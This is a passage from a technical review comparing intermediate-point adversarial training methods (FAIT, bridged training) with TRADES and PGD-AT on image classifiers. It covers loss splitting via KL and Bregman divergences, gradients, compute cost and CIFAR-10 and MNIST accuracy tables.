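The third cause is that the gradient itself changes from one step of the attack to the next. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) measured the cosine similarity of successive gradients during 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, using 3,000 correctly classified test images per network. The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for a network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for one trained with a budget of 0.2.

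The path depends on how many of the gradient's signs change from one step to the next. If the entries of the two gradients were roughly normally distributed, about 77% of the signs would stay the same at a similarity of 0.758 and about 56% at 0.198, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. In the network trained at 0.2, the gradients became more consistent later in the attack, so the path turned most in the early steps, which is when FAIT takes its copy.

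Durgule started each attack at a random point in the box, while FAIT starts next to the clean image, and the data set and networks also differ. The measurements therefore show that a PGD path can bend sharply, but not how far FAIT's point usually lies from the straight line on CIFAR-10.

### Cross-entropy or KL divergence in the attack

Bridged training uses a cross-entropy attack by default, as PGD-AT does. FAIT keeps the KL attack of TRADES, so that FAIT and TRADES train against the same kind of adversary. Papers still use this attack for TRADES baselines. *SORA*, for example, runs it for ten steps.

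A cross-entropy attack uses the label to lower the probability of the correct class, whereas a KL attack maximizes the change in the model's output, whatever its direction. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image. Lowering that probability to 0.85 gives a divergence of about 0.011, but raising it to 0.95 gives about 0.021. By this measure, the attack that makes the model more confident in the correct class is the more successful one.

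This matters most in the first steps. The KL divergence has no gradient at the clean image, so the starting noise determines the attack's initial direction. If the noise makes the model slightly more confident in the correct class, the gradient points towards even higher confidence. An image saved at step 2 could then be easier to classify than the clean one, which would violate Wu and colleagues' condition that x\* be more adversarial than x. A cross-entropy attack avoids this problem because it can start from the clean image without noise, where its gradient already points towards a higher loss on the correct label.

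The choice of attack also affects what a comparison with TRADES can show. FAIT differs from TRADES in the split and, at its best setting, in having a larger λ, while default bridged training differs in the split and the attack. When Kim and colleagues tested different values of m, they used the ordinary TRADES model for m = 1, so moving from m = 1 to m = 2 changed both the split and the attack. They also trained a version with the straight line and a KL attack, which is a cleaner test of the split. This version was also more robust than TRADES, but they ran it only once.

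### Other paths and more links

The journal version also describes a *step path*, an alternative to the straight line that consists of the attack's intermediate images. This is the same idea as FAIT's. Kim and colleagues trained one model for each of the four combinations of path and attack. The default, a straight line with a cross-entropy attack, had the highest robust accuracy.

Their explanation is that the split robustness loss exceeds the original loss more often on the step path, contrary to the inequality that motivates the split. But they saw this mainly in a network trained without attacks, and bridged training produces a different kind of network. Each combination was run only once, so small differences between the paths could also be due to chance.

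The result is also weak evidence for or against FAIT's choice of I = 2. Kim and colleagues illustrate the step path with a two-step attack, where the image after the first step becomes the intermediate point. If the same halving applies to ten steps, the intermediate point is the image after step 5. By then many colour values may have reached the edge of the budget, so that point could be much closer to x′ than FAIT's intermediate point is.

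Kim and colleagues found that m = 2 links gave the best robustness on CIFAR-10. Adding more links kept raising clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, as one would expect if each extra link makes the total penalty smaller while λ stays the same. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, they tried 2, 3, 5 and 10 links and chose 3. They also searched for a new λ, so the best number of links may depend on λ as well as on the data.

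### Computing cost

Almost all of the added computing time goes to running the network on x\* and passing gradients back through it. Computing the midpoint of two images and saving a copy take almost no time.

We can estimate the extra computation by counting pairs of forward and backward passes. TRADES with a ten-step attack needs ten pairs for the attack and two for the weight update, one on x and one on x′. An intermediate point adds a thirteenth pair, or about 8% more work. This matches the timings that Kim and colleagues report, which are about 1.2 seconds per training iteration for TRADES and 1.3 seconds for bridged training with a straight line.

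They also report about 1.2 seconds for the step path, and state that it needs no additional computation because the attack has already produced the intermediate image. However, the loss also needs the gradient of the output at x\* with respect to the weights, and the attack computes gradients only with respect to the input. A program could store and reuse the attack's forward pass, but would still need an extra backward computation. The reported times are too coarse to show whether this makes training slower, since PGD-AT also took about 1.2 seconds despite needing one pair fewer than TRADES. Wu and colleagues make the narrower claim that FAIT avoids the extra computation of *generating* x\*.

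Memory use also grows. With FAIT's batches of 512 images, each weight update involves 1,536 images instead of the 1,024 in TRADES. More links require proportionately more computation. With m = 10, there are nine intermediate points and 21 pairs of passes, 75% more than for TRADES.

### Why both algorithms keep the PGD adversary

FAIT keeps x′ in the loss, although training only on x\* would be a simpler way to make training easier. Wu and colleagues considered this alternative when they compared FAIT with friendly adversarial training (FAT), a 2020 method that stops the attack soon after the model misclassifies the image. FAT also makes the loss easier to reduce, but it never trains on the ten-step adversary. They argue that this limits its robustness, because attacks are harder to resist on unseen images than on training images. A model trained only on weakened attacks therefore has less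 margin against full-strength ones.

The structure of the loss gives a second reason. If the model classifies x correctly and x′ incorrectly, the predicted class must change between x and x\* or between x\* and x′, so at least one of the two divergences is above zero. The split can therefore reduce the penalty for a successful attack but cannot remove it. Kim and colleagues use the same argument, for two classes and any number of intermediate points, to prove that a loss of this form bounds the model's error under attack.

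That argument fails if the chain stops at x\*, because the penalty is then zero for any model that gives identical outputs on x and x\*, even if it misclassifies x′.

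## What the split does to the loss and its gradients

Splitting the robustness loss changes both its value and its gradient. Wu and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the model's outputs, the split loss is no higher than the original, and they infer that it is easier to minimise. Kim and colleagues instead argue for the split on the grounds that the intermediate output weakens the part of the gradient that shrinks the clean margin. Both mathematical results hold under their conditions, but neither shows whether the split makes training easier, because lowering the robustness weight λ would have much the same effects.

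### KL divergence as a Bregman divergence

Wu and colleagues treat the KL divergence as one member of a larger family, the Bregman divergences. Take a smooth, strictly convex function ψ and draw its tangent at a point q. The tangent lies below the function everywhere except at q, where they touch. The Bregman divergence from p to q is the height of the gap between them at p:

$$\Delta_\psi(p,q) = \psi(p) - \Big[\psi(q) + \sum_i \frac{\partial\psi}{\partial q_i}\,(p_i - q_i)\Big]$$

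The square brackets contain the height of the tangent at p. If ψ(p) is the sum of the squared entries of p, the divergence is the squared distance between p and q. The KL divergence comes from the negative entropy, ψ(p) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, as Chodrow (2025), in *Equivalence of Informations Characterizes Bregman Divergences*, also notes. The derivative of this function with respect to its i-th entry, taken at q, is log qᵢ + 1, so

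$$\Delta_\psi(p,q) = \sum_i p_i\log p_i - \sum_i q_i \log q_i - \sum_i (\log q_i + 1)(p_i - q_i) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \sum_i (p_i - q_i)$$

The last sum is zero because the entries of p and of q both add up to 1. What remains is KL(p‖q).

With two classes, we can show all of this by plotting the negative entropy against the probability of the correct class. The curve is U-shaped, 0 at both ends and lowest, at about −0.69, in the middle. Wu and colleagues picture training as images moving along this curve towards their label, at the right-hand end. The PGD-AT loss is the gap, measured at the label, between the curve and its tangent at the attacked output. The robustness loss of TRADES is the gap between the curve and the same tangent, measured at the clean output.

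### Why two links can cost less than one

Let p, q and r be the model's outputs on the clean image x, the intermediate image x\* and the attacked image x′. Writing out three Bregman divergences and cancelling terms gives the three-point identity, which *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) credits to Chen and Teboulle's work of 1993. For the KL divergence it reads

$$KL(p\,\|\,r) - \big[KL(p\,\|\,q) + KL(q\,\|\,r)\big] = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\log\frac{q_i}{r_i}$$

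The left-hand side is the original loss minus the split loss, so the split lowers the loss when the sum on the right is positive and raises it when the sum is negative.

The first lemma in Wu and colleagues' paper covers the case where q lies on the straight segment between p and r. They leave the proof to a supplement, but the identity gives a short one. Suppose q = αp + (1 − α)r, with α strictly between 0 and 1. Then p − q equals (1 − α)(p − r) and q − r equals α(p − r), so the saving is

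$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\sum_i (q_i - r_i)(\log q_i - \log r_i)$$

The logarithm is increasing, so the two brackets in each term have the same sign and no term is negative. The sum of the two links is therefore never larger than the direct divergence. The two are equal only if the attack has not changed the output, or if q coincides with p or r.

Suppose the outputs are (0.9, 0.1) on the clean image, (0.6, 0.4) on the intermediate one and (0.3, 0.7) on the attacked one. The divergence between the clean and attacked outputs is 0.794. The divergence is 0.226 from clean to intermediate and 0.192 from intermediate to attacked, which add up to 0.418, so the split cuts the loss by nearly half.

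The KL divergence behaves more like a squared distance than a distance, so splitting a straight path can reduce the total. One step of length 2 has a square of 4, while two steps of length 1 have squares that add up to 2. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* extends the comparison to triangles. The two-link sum is larger than the direct divergence if the angle at the middle point is acute, equal to it if the angle is right, and smaller if the angle is obtuse.

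### Ranking PGD-AT, TRADES and FAIT

Wu and colleagues apply the lemma to both the PGD-AT loss and the robustness loss. With two classes, a successful attack leaves the clean output between the label and the attacked output, so the clean output splits the PGD-AT loss just as x\* splits the robustness loss. With λ = 1, the TRADES loss is therefore no higher than the PGD-AT loss, and the FAIT loss is no higher than the TRADES loss. For the outputs above, the losses are 1.204 for PGD-AT, 0.900 for TRADES and 0.524 for FAIT.

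The comparison between TRADES and PGD-AT often still holds with more classes, and it always does when no other class loses a larger fraction of its probability under attack than the correct class. The robustness loss is an average of the log ratios log(pᵢ/rᵢ), weighted by the clean probabilities pᵢ, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the correct class has the largest log ratio, that log ratio equals the label's divergence from the attacked output minus its divergence from the clean one.

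The full ranking applies only at λ = 1, but FAIT's default is λ = 12. For the same three outputs, FAIT has a loss of 5.13 at that default, and TRADES has a loss of 4.87 at its common setting of λ = 6. Both are about four times the PGD-AT loss. Wu and colleagues argue that the lower loss at equal weight lets the trainer raise λ and get more robustness. Evidence for easier training therefore has to come from models trained at those larger weights, where the ranking no longer applies.

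### Where the lemma can fail

With three or more classes, an intermediate output can easily lie off the segment. Suppose the first class is correct and the outputs are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on the clean image, (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) on the intermediate image and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) on the attacked one. The divergences over the two links are 0.394 and 0.887, a total of 1.281, while the direct divergence is 0.914, so the split raises the loss by 40%. This happens even though the intermediate image's probability for the correct class lies between the other two.

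Class scores make the reason easier to see. A classifier turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total. For such outputs, the identity that Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives gives

$$\text{saving} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\big(z_i(x^*) - z_i(x')\big)$$

The first factor is the change in probability over the first link, and the second is the change in score over the second link. The split reduces the loss most when the second half of the attack continues in the direction of the first. In the three-class example, the first link moves 0.4 of the probability to the third class, and the second link then redirects the attack to the second class. An untargeted attack could do this if it first pushed the image towards one wrong class and then switched to a more effective one.

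Kim and colleagues use a looser condition than lying on the straight segment. With two classes, they assume that the probability of the correct class only falls along the path from x to x′. With more classes, they assume that each class's probability either only rises or only falls along the path. Each product (pᵢ − qᵢ)(log qᵢ − log rᵢ) is then zero or positive, so the saving cannot be negative. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of links. Every point on the segment meets this condition, as do many points off it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because positive terms can outweigh negative ones.

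Both conditions concern the model's outputs, but the trainer chooses an image, so Kim and colleagues measured how often the split loss was lower in practice. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with ten steps of PGD on three networks, one trained without attacks, one with PGD-AT and one with TRADES. With straight-line interpolation and a cross-entropy attack, the split loss was lower on about 80% of images and higher on the rest. They did not test a network trained with the split itself. They suspect that the condition is harder to meet on CIFAR-100, where 100 probabilities would each have to move in one direction.

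### A lower loss without a better model

Even where the split does lower the loss, the inference to easier optimisation is doubtful. Halving λ also lowers the loss, and no one would call that a new way to make the same problem easier. For small changes, a midpoint split has almost the same effect. If the attack changes each probability by a small amount δᵢ, then

$$KL(p\,\|\,p+\delta) \approx \frac12 \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i}$$

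A link half as long adds a quarter as much loss, so the two links together add about half the original loss. In the two-class example, where the changes are large, the total is still close to half, at 53%.

For squared error, the split exactly halves the loss when q is midway between p and r. Wu and colleagues also tried FAIT with this loss, starting from SCORE, a variant of TRADES that uses squared error instead of the KL divergence. They used λ = 4 for SCORE and λ = 8 for FAIT. Doubling the weight would restore a loss that the split had halved, although the output for FAIT's second-step image need not be exactly midway.

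The following argument extends this reasoning to many links and appears in neither paper. Suppose the outputs change smoothly along the path, and the trainer divides it into m equal links. The output changes by about 1/m of the total across each link, so each link's divergence is proportional to 1/m², and the sum over all m links is proportional to 1/m. *Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2024) proves a limit of this form for sampling algorithms that move gradually from one probability distribution to another. In that result, the sum of divergences over T steps equals a constant divided by 2T, with an error of at most order 1/T².

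In the table, the probability of the correct class falls in equal steps from 0.9 to 0.3 along a path. The last column replaces the KL divergence with a hinge loss, which behaves differently, as explained below.

| Number of links m | Sum of KL divergences | Sum of hinge losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.794 | 2.862 |
| 2 | 0.418 | 1.453 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 2.000 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 3.313 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 5.353 |

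The model is the same in every row, and the attack always fools it. Adding enough links would make the KL sum as small as desired without changing any weights. At a fixed λ, the total loss would then approach the cross-entropy on clean images, which is the loss used in ordinary training. This fits the finding that, on CIFAR-10 with λ fixed at 5, increasing the number of links beyond two raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

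A fair test of whether the split makes optimisation easier therefore needs a measure that the split itself does not change. One could train a model with each loss and compare their direct divergences, or compare robust accuracy for both losses over a wide range of λ.

### The bound on robust error

Kim and colleagues' bound on the error under attack covers two classes, where a single score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other. It extends the bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for TRADES:

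$$R_{rob}(f) - R^*_{nat} \;\le\; h^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\phi\Big(c\, f\big(\gamma(\tfrac{k}{m})\big)\, f\big(\gamma(\tfrac{k+1}{m})\big)\Big)$$

On the left, R_rob is the model's error under attack and R\*_nat is the lowest clean error any classifier could reach. On the right, φ is a surrogate loss, a smoother stand-in for counting errors. R_φ is its average on clean images, and R\*_φ is the lowest possible value of that average. The inverse function h⁻¹ converts excess surrogate loss into a limit on excess error, and c is any positive constant. The final sum runs over the links of the path γ.

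The surrogate, such as the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), must never be negative and must be at least 1 at zero. If the attack changes the predicted class, the two scores of at least one link have a product that is zero or negative. That link contributes at least 1 and the others can't contribute a negative amount, so the image adds at least 1 to the sum, however many links there are.

The last column of the table shows this for c = 1, with the log-odds of the correct class as the score. The hinge sum never falls below 1. It decreases from one link to two, which tightens the bound, but then it increases. Short links near the decision boundary have products close to zero, so each contributes about 1. Adding links adds more of these contributions, so with many links the bound is still valid but nearly useless.

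The KL divergence does not have the property that the proof relies on. Outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) lie on opposite sides of the boundary, but the divergence between them is only 0.0008. The theorem therefore does not cover the loss that bridged training minimises, and the same gap exists in TRADES. Zhang and colleagues call their step from the two-class bound to a multi-class loss a heuristic. They tested the bound on the handwritten digits 1 and 3 using the hinge loss, and the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007.

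Kim and colleagues left the requirement at zero out of their 2021 theorem and added it in the journal version. They also describe the split loss as a tighter bound than the TRADES loss because its KL sum is lower. But the split loss is not guaranteed to be a bound when it uses the KL divergence, so a lower sum is not enough to show that it is a tighter one.

### The gradient of the split loss

The gradient shows more directly what the intermediate output changes. Differentiating both links with respect to the weights gives the formula that Kim and colleagues use:

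$$\nabla\big[KL(p\,\|\,q)+KL(q\,\|\,r)\big] = \sum_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\nabla p_i + \sum_i\Big(\log\frac{q_i}{r_i}-\frac{p_i}{q_i}\Big)\nabla q_i - \sum_i \frac{q_i}{r_i}\,\nabla r_i$$

In TRADES, each clean probability pᵢ has the coefficient log(pᵢ/rᵢ), and these coefficients push the clean margin down. The split replaces them with log(pᵢ/qᵢ). Kim and colleagues call q an *intermediate probability* if the correct class's probability in q is between its values in p and r, and every wrong class's probability rises from p to q and again from q to r. When q meets this definition, each coefficient is closer to zero than in TRADES, so the push on the clean margin is weaker.

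The table shows how strongly gradient descent pushes the probability of the correct class on each image, before multiplying by λ. The two-class outputs are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Image | TRADES | Split loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Down, 3.04 | Down, 1.79 |
| Intermediate | – | Down, 0.003 |
| Attacked | Up, 2.86 | Up, 1.43 |

The downward push on the clean image falls by 41%, as the argument predicts, but the useful upward push on the attacked image falls by 50%. The intermediate image receives almost no push, because the first link pushes its probability up and the second pushes it down by nearly the same amount. With ten links, the pushes on the clean and attacked images would fall to 0.54 and 0.29. In this example, the split mostly acts like a smaller λ, though it weakens the smoothing slightly more than the pull on the margin.

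Kim and colleagues do not calculate the combined effect of these pushes, which depends on how the probabilities move together. Suppose a change in the weights moves all of them by the same amount. The net push is 0.19 downward in TRADES and 0.37 downward in the split loss, so the split makes the conflict worse. If the attack lowers the probability only to 0.6, and the intermediate output is 0.75, the net push falls from 0.54 to 0.37, so the split helps. Real networks do not move all probabilities equally, so whether the split helps has to be measured.

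The robustness weight λ also matters. Kim and colleagues set it to 5 for both TRADES and bridged training, but the split roughly halves the gradients from the robustness loss. The cross-entropy on clean images therefore has about twice the relative influence, and it always pushes the clean margin up. A TRADES model with λ = 2.5 would be the natural control, but their training measurements do not include one.

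### FAIT's loss curves

Wu and colleagues tested their claim about difficulty by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at λ = 9 and plotting the direct and split robustness losses. After each epoch, they averaged each loss over a thousand training images, using the attack's second step as the intermediate point. The split loss was lower throughout training, both in this run and in a second one that added a term rewarding less confident outputs.

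Both curves come from the same TRADES-trained model. They confirm that the split lowers the loss on average for real attacks, which the lemma does not guarantee because its condition need not hold with ten classes. But no model in the plot was trained with the split loss, so the curves don't show whether gradient descent reduces that loss more easily. Halving the direct loss would also produce a lower curve.

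The larger weights usable with FAIT are somewhat better evidence, because they come from models trained with each method. In Wu and colleagues' search, TRADES was most robust at λ = 9 and FAIT at λ = 12. If the split only halved the loss, we would expect FAIT's best weight to be about 18. The actual shift is smaller, though the search used steps of 3 and robustness changed little near the best values.

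### Margins during training

Kim and colleagues measured the training of bridged models more directly. They trained Wide-ResNet-28-10, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, TRADES and bridged training, for 100 epochs at ε = 8/255. During training they calculated the *expected margin increase*,

$$-\nabla_\theta M(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell$$

where ℓ is the method's whole loss and M(x) is the output margin on the clean image. For a small enough step, the margin changes by this amount times the learning rate.

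Over the first 40 epochs, both the expected increase and the actual margin were larger for bridged training than for TRADES. This is the main evidence that the weaker pull has a real effect, since the measurement includes all the pushes, not only the one on the clean output. But the measurement also includes the cross-entropy term, so a TRADES model with a smaller λ might show the same pattern.

After epoch 40, when the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value, bridged training had the largest expected increase of the three methods, but its actual margin stayed above TRADES's and below PGD-AT's. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lower learning rate, which makes the actual increase smaller for the same expected increase. Even so, the expected increase only loosely predicts the final margins.

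At the end of training, many more images had margins close to 1 under bridged training than under TRADES, both with and without an attack. Fewer images had a large divergence between their clean and attacked outputs than under PGD-AT. The bridged model misclassified 14.9% of clean images, against 17.8% for TRADES. An attack flipped the correct prediction on another 28.8%, against 31.6% for PGD-AT. Together with the robust accuracies reported for the two older methods, these figures imply about 14.5% clean errors for PGD-AT and 29.2% flipped predictions for TRADES, so the bridged model made slightly more clean errors than PGD-AT and had slightly fewer flipped predictions than TRADES.

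That combination is harder to explain by a smaller λ alone. A smaller λ should reduce clean errors but allow more flipped predictions, and flipped predictions did not increase here. Bridged training also used a cross-entropy attack, while TRADES used a KL attack, so part of the difference may come from the attack.

### Gradient size

Kim and colleagues divided the size of each method's gradient by its loss over the first 2,000 batches. Bridged training had the largest normalised gradient, ahead of TRADES, which they take as a sign that it leaves the poor region around its initial weights faster. In the journal version, they extended the measurement to the end of training, and bridged training still had the largest normalised gradient.

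Dividing the gradient by the loss corrects for a constant that multiplies the whole loss, but it can also favour a method only because its loss is closer to zero. For example, the loss θ² has gradient 2θ, so its normalised gradient is 2/θ. This rises from 2 at θ = 1 to 20 at θ = 0.1, even though the gradient itself is ten times smaller at the second point. The KL divergence has a similar shape near its minimum, so a split that lowers the loss can raise the normalised gradient without making any step more effective.

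The persistence of the gap is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues interpreted large gradients late in adversarial training as a sign that the weights were still oscillating. Even if large gradients help a model leave a bad region early in training, equally large gradients at the end could mean that it has not settled.

### A common yardstick on MNIST

The most informative of these measurements comes from MNIST at ε = 0.35, the largest budget at which PGD-AT still trained. Kim and colleagues calculated the direct divergence between clean and attacked outputs for models from all three methods, so the split did not affect the metric.

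| MNIST, ε = 0.35 | PGD-AT | TRADES | Bridged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean margin | 0.948 | 0.939 | 0.950 |
| Average direct divergence | 0.674 | 0.656 | 0.416 |

The model trained on the split loss ended with a much lower direct divergence than the TRADES model, even though TRADES minimises that divergence explicitly. A smaller effective λ cannot easily explain this, because it should allow a larger divergence. The result suggests that the split loss is easier to optimise near the budget where training begins to fail.

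The clean margins hardly differ, though, which does not fit the proposed mechanism so well. With bridged training, 91.88% of clean images had a margin above 0.9, compared with 91.71% for TRADES. On attacked images, the shares were 79.71% and 75.94%. If the main benefit came from releasing the clean margin, the larger gain should have appeared on the clean images. On MNIST, the split seems instead to help the model raise its outputs on attacked images towards its clean outputs, which were already confident.

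## Measured results against PGD adversarial training and TRADES

On ResNet-18 at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, adding an intermediate point to TRADES raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The gain is much larger at budgets where TRADES trains badly. At 8/255, simpler changes to the loss give most of the same gain without an intermediate point, and the training recipe can affect accuracy more than either change.

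### FAIT and TRADES over a range of weights

FAIT uses the same attack as TRADES, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of the split. Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs after a five-epoch warm-up, with three runs at each setting. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. The last column shows TRADES with an added entropy term.

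| λ | TRADES | FAIT | TRADES with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.62 / 46.92 | 84.98 / 46.84 | 87.14 / 44.22 |
| 6 | 81.45 / 48.04 | 83.20 / 48.82 | 85.64 / 46.58 |
| 9 | 79.42 / 48.53 | 81.37 / 49.40 | 84.69 / 47.82 |
| 12 | 77.91 / 48.20 | 80.31 / 49.41 | 83.52 / 48.71 |
| 15 | 76.60 / 48.39 | 79.03 / 49.15 | 82.54 / 48.39 |
| 18 | 75.74 / 47.72 | 78.36 / 49.05 | 81.58 / 48.69 |
| 21 | 75.03 / 47.64 | 77.18 / 48.72 | 81.23 / 49.04 |

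TRADES stops gaining robustness at λ = 9. Raising λ from 9 to 21 lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points and robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Wu and colleagues took this saturation as a sign that the robustness loss is hard to minimise, because a heavier penalty should produce a more robust model. The split in FAIT raises the limit, but robust accuracy still saturates at about 49.4%.

At their best settings, FAIT leads TRADES by 0.88 points, or 88 of the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation between runs was 0.1 points for FAIT and 0.19 for TRADES, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the lead. PGD-AT, which has no weight to tune, reached 83.59% accuracy on clean images and 45.83% under AutoAttack. FAIT at λ = 6 has nearly the same clean accuracy and is three points more accurate under AutoAttack.

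### Whether the split only lowers the weight

No TRADES model in the table with a smaller λ matches FAIT on both clean accuracy and robustness. This suggests that the split does more than shrink the robustness loss, since a smaller λ would do that too. FAIT at λ = 9 and TRADES at λ = 6 have almost the same clean accuracy, 81.37% and 81.45%, but FAIT is 1.36 points more robust.

If we interpolate linearly between the TRADES settings, FAIT with weights λ from 6 to 21 has the same clean accuracy as TRADES with 0.60 to 0.68 times the weight. The split therefore acts partly like reducing λ by about a third. But at equal clean accuracy, FAIT is also more robust than TRADES, by about 1.7 points when FAIT uses λ = 6 and 0.4 points when it uses λ = 21. Changing λ does not give TRADES this extra robustness.

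FAIT beats TRADES at every clean accuracy, but at one of them it is less robust than helper-based adversarial training (HAT), a 2021 method that tries to reduce excessive margins. When Wu and colleagues ran HAT, it reached 84.98% on clean images and 48.63% under AutoAttack. FAIT at λ = 3 had the same clean accuracy and scored 1.8 points lower under AutoAttack, although its runs at that weight varied by more than a point.

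The position of the intermediate point seems to matter little for robust accuracy. At λ = 12, saving the copy after any step from 1 to 9 gave between 48.46% and 49.41% under AutoAttack, with the three highest values at steps 2, 7 and 6. Clean accuracy followed more of a pattern, with 79.3% to 80.6% for copies from the first three steps and 77.7% to 79.0% for later ones, close to the 77.91% of TRADES at the same weight. This fits the earlier argument that a late copy nearly coincides with x′, so the loss reverts to the TRADES loss. Robust accuracy should then also fall towards the 48.20% of TRADES, yet step 7 gave 49.27%. Either a small difference between x\* and x′ is enough to improve robust accuracy, or differences of half a point in these results are noise.

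The default of I = 2 is the best of nine values on the test images, and λ = 12 is the best of seven, so 49.41% slightly overstates the method's performance. The average over all nine values of I is 48.97%, 0.44 points above the best TRADES result.

### Bridged training at 8/255

Kim and colleagues tested bridged training mainly on Wide-ResNet-28-10, using a 30-epoch schedule and λ = 5 for both TRADES and their method. They repeated the comparison with a longer schedule and with several common additions to adversarial training. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack. The plain ResNet-18 results appear only in the first version of the paper, from 2021.

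| Training at ε = 8/255 | PGD-AT | TRADES | Bridged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, 30 epochs | 50.87 | 48.90 | 52.41 |
| Wide-ResNet, 100 epochs, selected checkpoint | 50.39 | 49.25 | 51.68 |
| Wide-ResNet, 100 epochs, last checkpoint | 44.61 | 50.05 | 46.28 |
| Wide-ResNet, 500,000 extra images | 58.41 | 59.45 | 59.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 48.06 | 47.88 | 48.44 |
| ResNet-18, averaged weights | 48.05 | 48.61 | 48.80 |
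| ResNet-18, adversarial weight perturbation | 49.60 | 51.05 | 50.42 |

In the 30-epoch runs, bridged training leads TRADES by 3.5 points under AutoAttack and by 2.6 on clean images. The lead is smaller or reversed in every other set-up. It is 0.6 points on ResNet-18 and 0.09 with 500,000 extra training images, where clean accuracy is also nearly equal (89.61% against 89.73%). The runs with extra images also lasted 200 epochs, so the longer training may have closed the gap rather than the extra data. With adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), TRADES leads by 0.6 points.

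Kim and colleagues' ResNet-18 results agree well with those of Wu and colleagues. In Kim and colleagues' experiment (λ = 5), the split raised clean accuracy from 80.91% to 83.56% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.88% to 48.44%. In Wu and colleagues' experiment (λ = 6), it raised clean accuracy from 81.45% to 83.20% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.04% to 48.82%. The two groups used different attacks and different intermediate points, but both measured a gain of about two points on clean images and between half a point and one point under AutoAttack. This is probably the best estimate of the split's effect on a small network at a fixed weight.

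Bridged training's lead over PGD-AT is much clearer under targeted attacks. On Wide-ResNet, PGD-AT did slightly better against the untargeted self-tuning PGD attack, with 54.02% accuracy compared to 53.38% for bridged training. The targeted version, which tries to push each image into particular wrong classes, lowered PGD-AT's accuracy to 50.89% but bridged training's only to 53.15%.

### Checkpoints and baselines

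The 100-epoch runs show *robust overfitting*. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that robust accuracy on test images usually peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls. Between the selected checkpoint and the last one, PGD-AT lost 5.8 points and bridged training lost 5.4, while TRADES gained 0.8. TRADES therefore had the best final model, with 86.37% accuracy on clean images and 50.05% under AutoAttack.

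Kim and colleagues selected the checkpoint by its accuracy under ten-step PGD on the first batch of the *test* set, which slightly overstates the selected model's accuracy on new images. The choice of attack probably distorted the comparison more, because the TRADES checkpoint selected using PGD is weaker under AutoAttack than the final checkpoint. If the better of the two checkpoints under AutoAttack is used for each method, bridged training's lead over TRADES falls from 2.4 points to 1.6, and its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower.

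Wu and colleagues also kept the epoch with the best PGD accuracy, but they do not say which images they used to measure it. If they too used test images, every method in their comparison had the same opportunity to benefit, but a method whose robustness peaks sharply and then declines gains more from this choice than one whose robustness stays level.

The two groups got different results on which baseline is stronger. On Wide-ResNet, PGD-AT beat TRADES by two points in the 30-epoch runs. In Wu and colleagues' runs on ResNet-18, the best TRADES model beat PGD-AT by 2.7 points. The different networks do not fully explain this, because Kim and colleagues measured 48.06% for PGD-AT on ResNet-18, while Wu and colleagues measured only 45.83%. FAIT's lead over PGD-AT would be 1.4 points instead of 3.6 if it were calculated from the higher figure.

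The TRADES baseline on Wide-ResNet also looks weak. Moving from ResNet-18 to Wide-ResNet raised PGD-AT by 2.8 points and bridged training by 4.0, but TRADES by only 1.0. Bridged training with λ = 1 scored 89.71% on clean images and 49.11% under AutoAttack, beating TRADES by 7.5 points on clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. Such a wide gap suggests that the short schedule, or a weight of 5, did not suit TRADES.

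### The attack, the path and the number of links

The 3.5-point lead over TRADES might come from the cross-entropy attack instead of the split. Kim and colleagues ran each of the four combinations of attack and path once, again on Wide-ResNet with the short schedule, which helps separate the two explanations. The table cells show clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Intermediate point | Cross-entropy attack | KL attack |
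|---|---|---|
| On the straight line | 85.14 / 52.41 | 86.59 / 51.37 |
| From the attack's path | 83.07 / 51.56 | 84.53 / 51.89 |

With the KL attack, both versions still beat TRADES (48.90%) by 2.5 and 3.0 points. The attack therefore seems to account for less than a third of the lead, though these are single runs. The combination closest to FAIT, a KL attack with a point from the attack's path, was the second most robust of the four.

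Raising λ from 1 to 5 increased the robust accuracy of bridged training from 49.11% to 52.41%, and values from 6 to 8 changed it by less than 0.1 points. At λ = 4, bridged training matches PGD-AT's clean accuracy of 85.65% and has 1.2 points higher robust accuracy. At λ = 8, its clean accuracy is close to that of TRADES at λ = 5, and its robust accuracy is 3.5 points higher. But Kim and colleagues ran TRADES at only one weight in these experiments, so their results do not give a TRADES curve like the one for FAIT.

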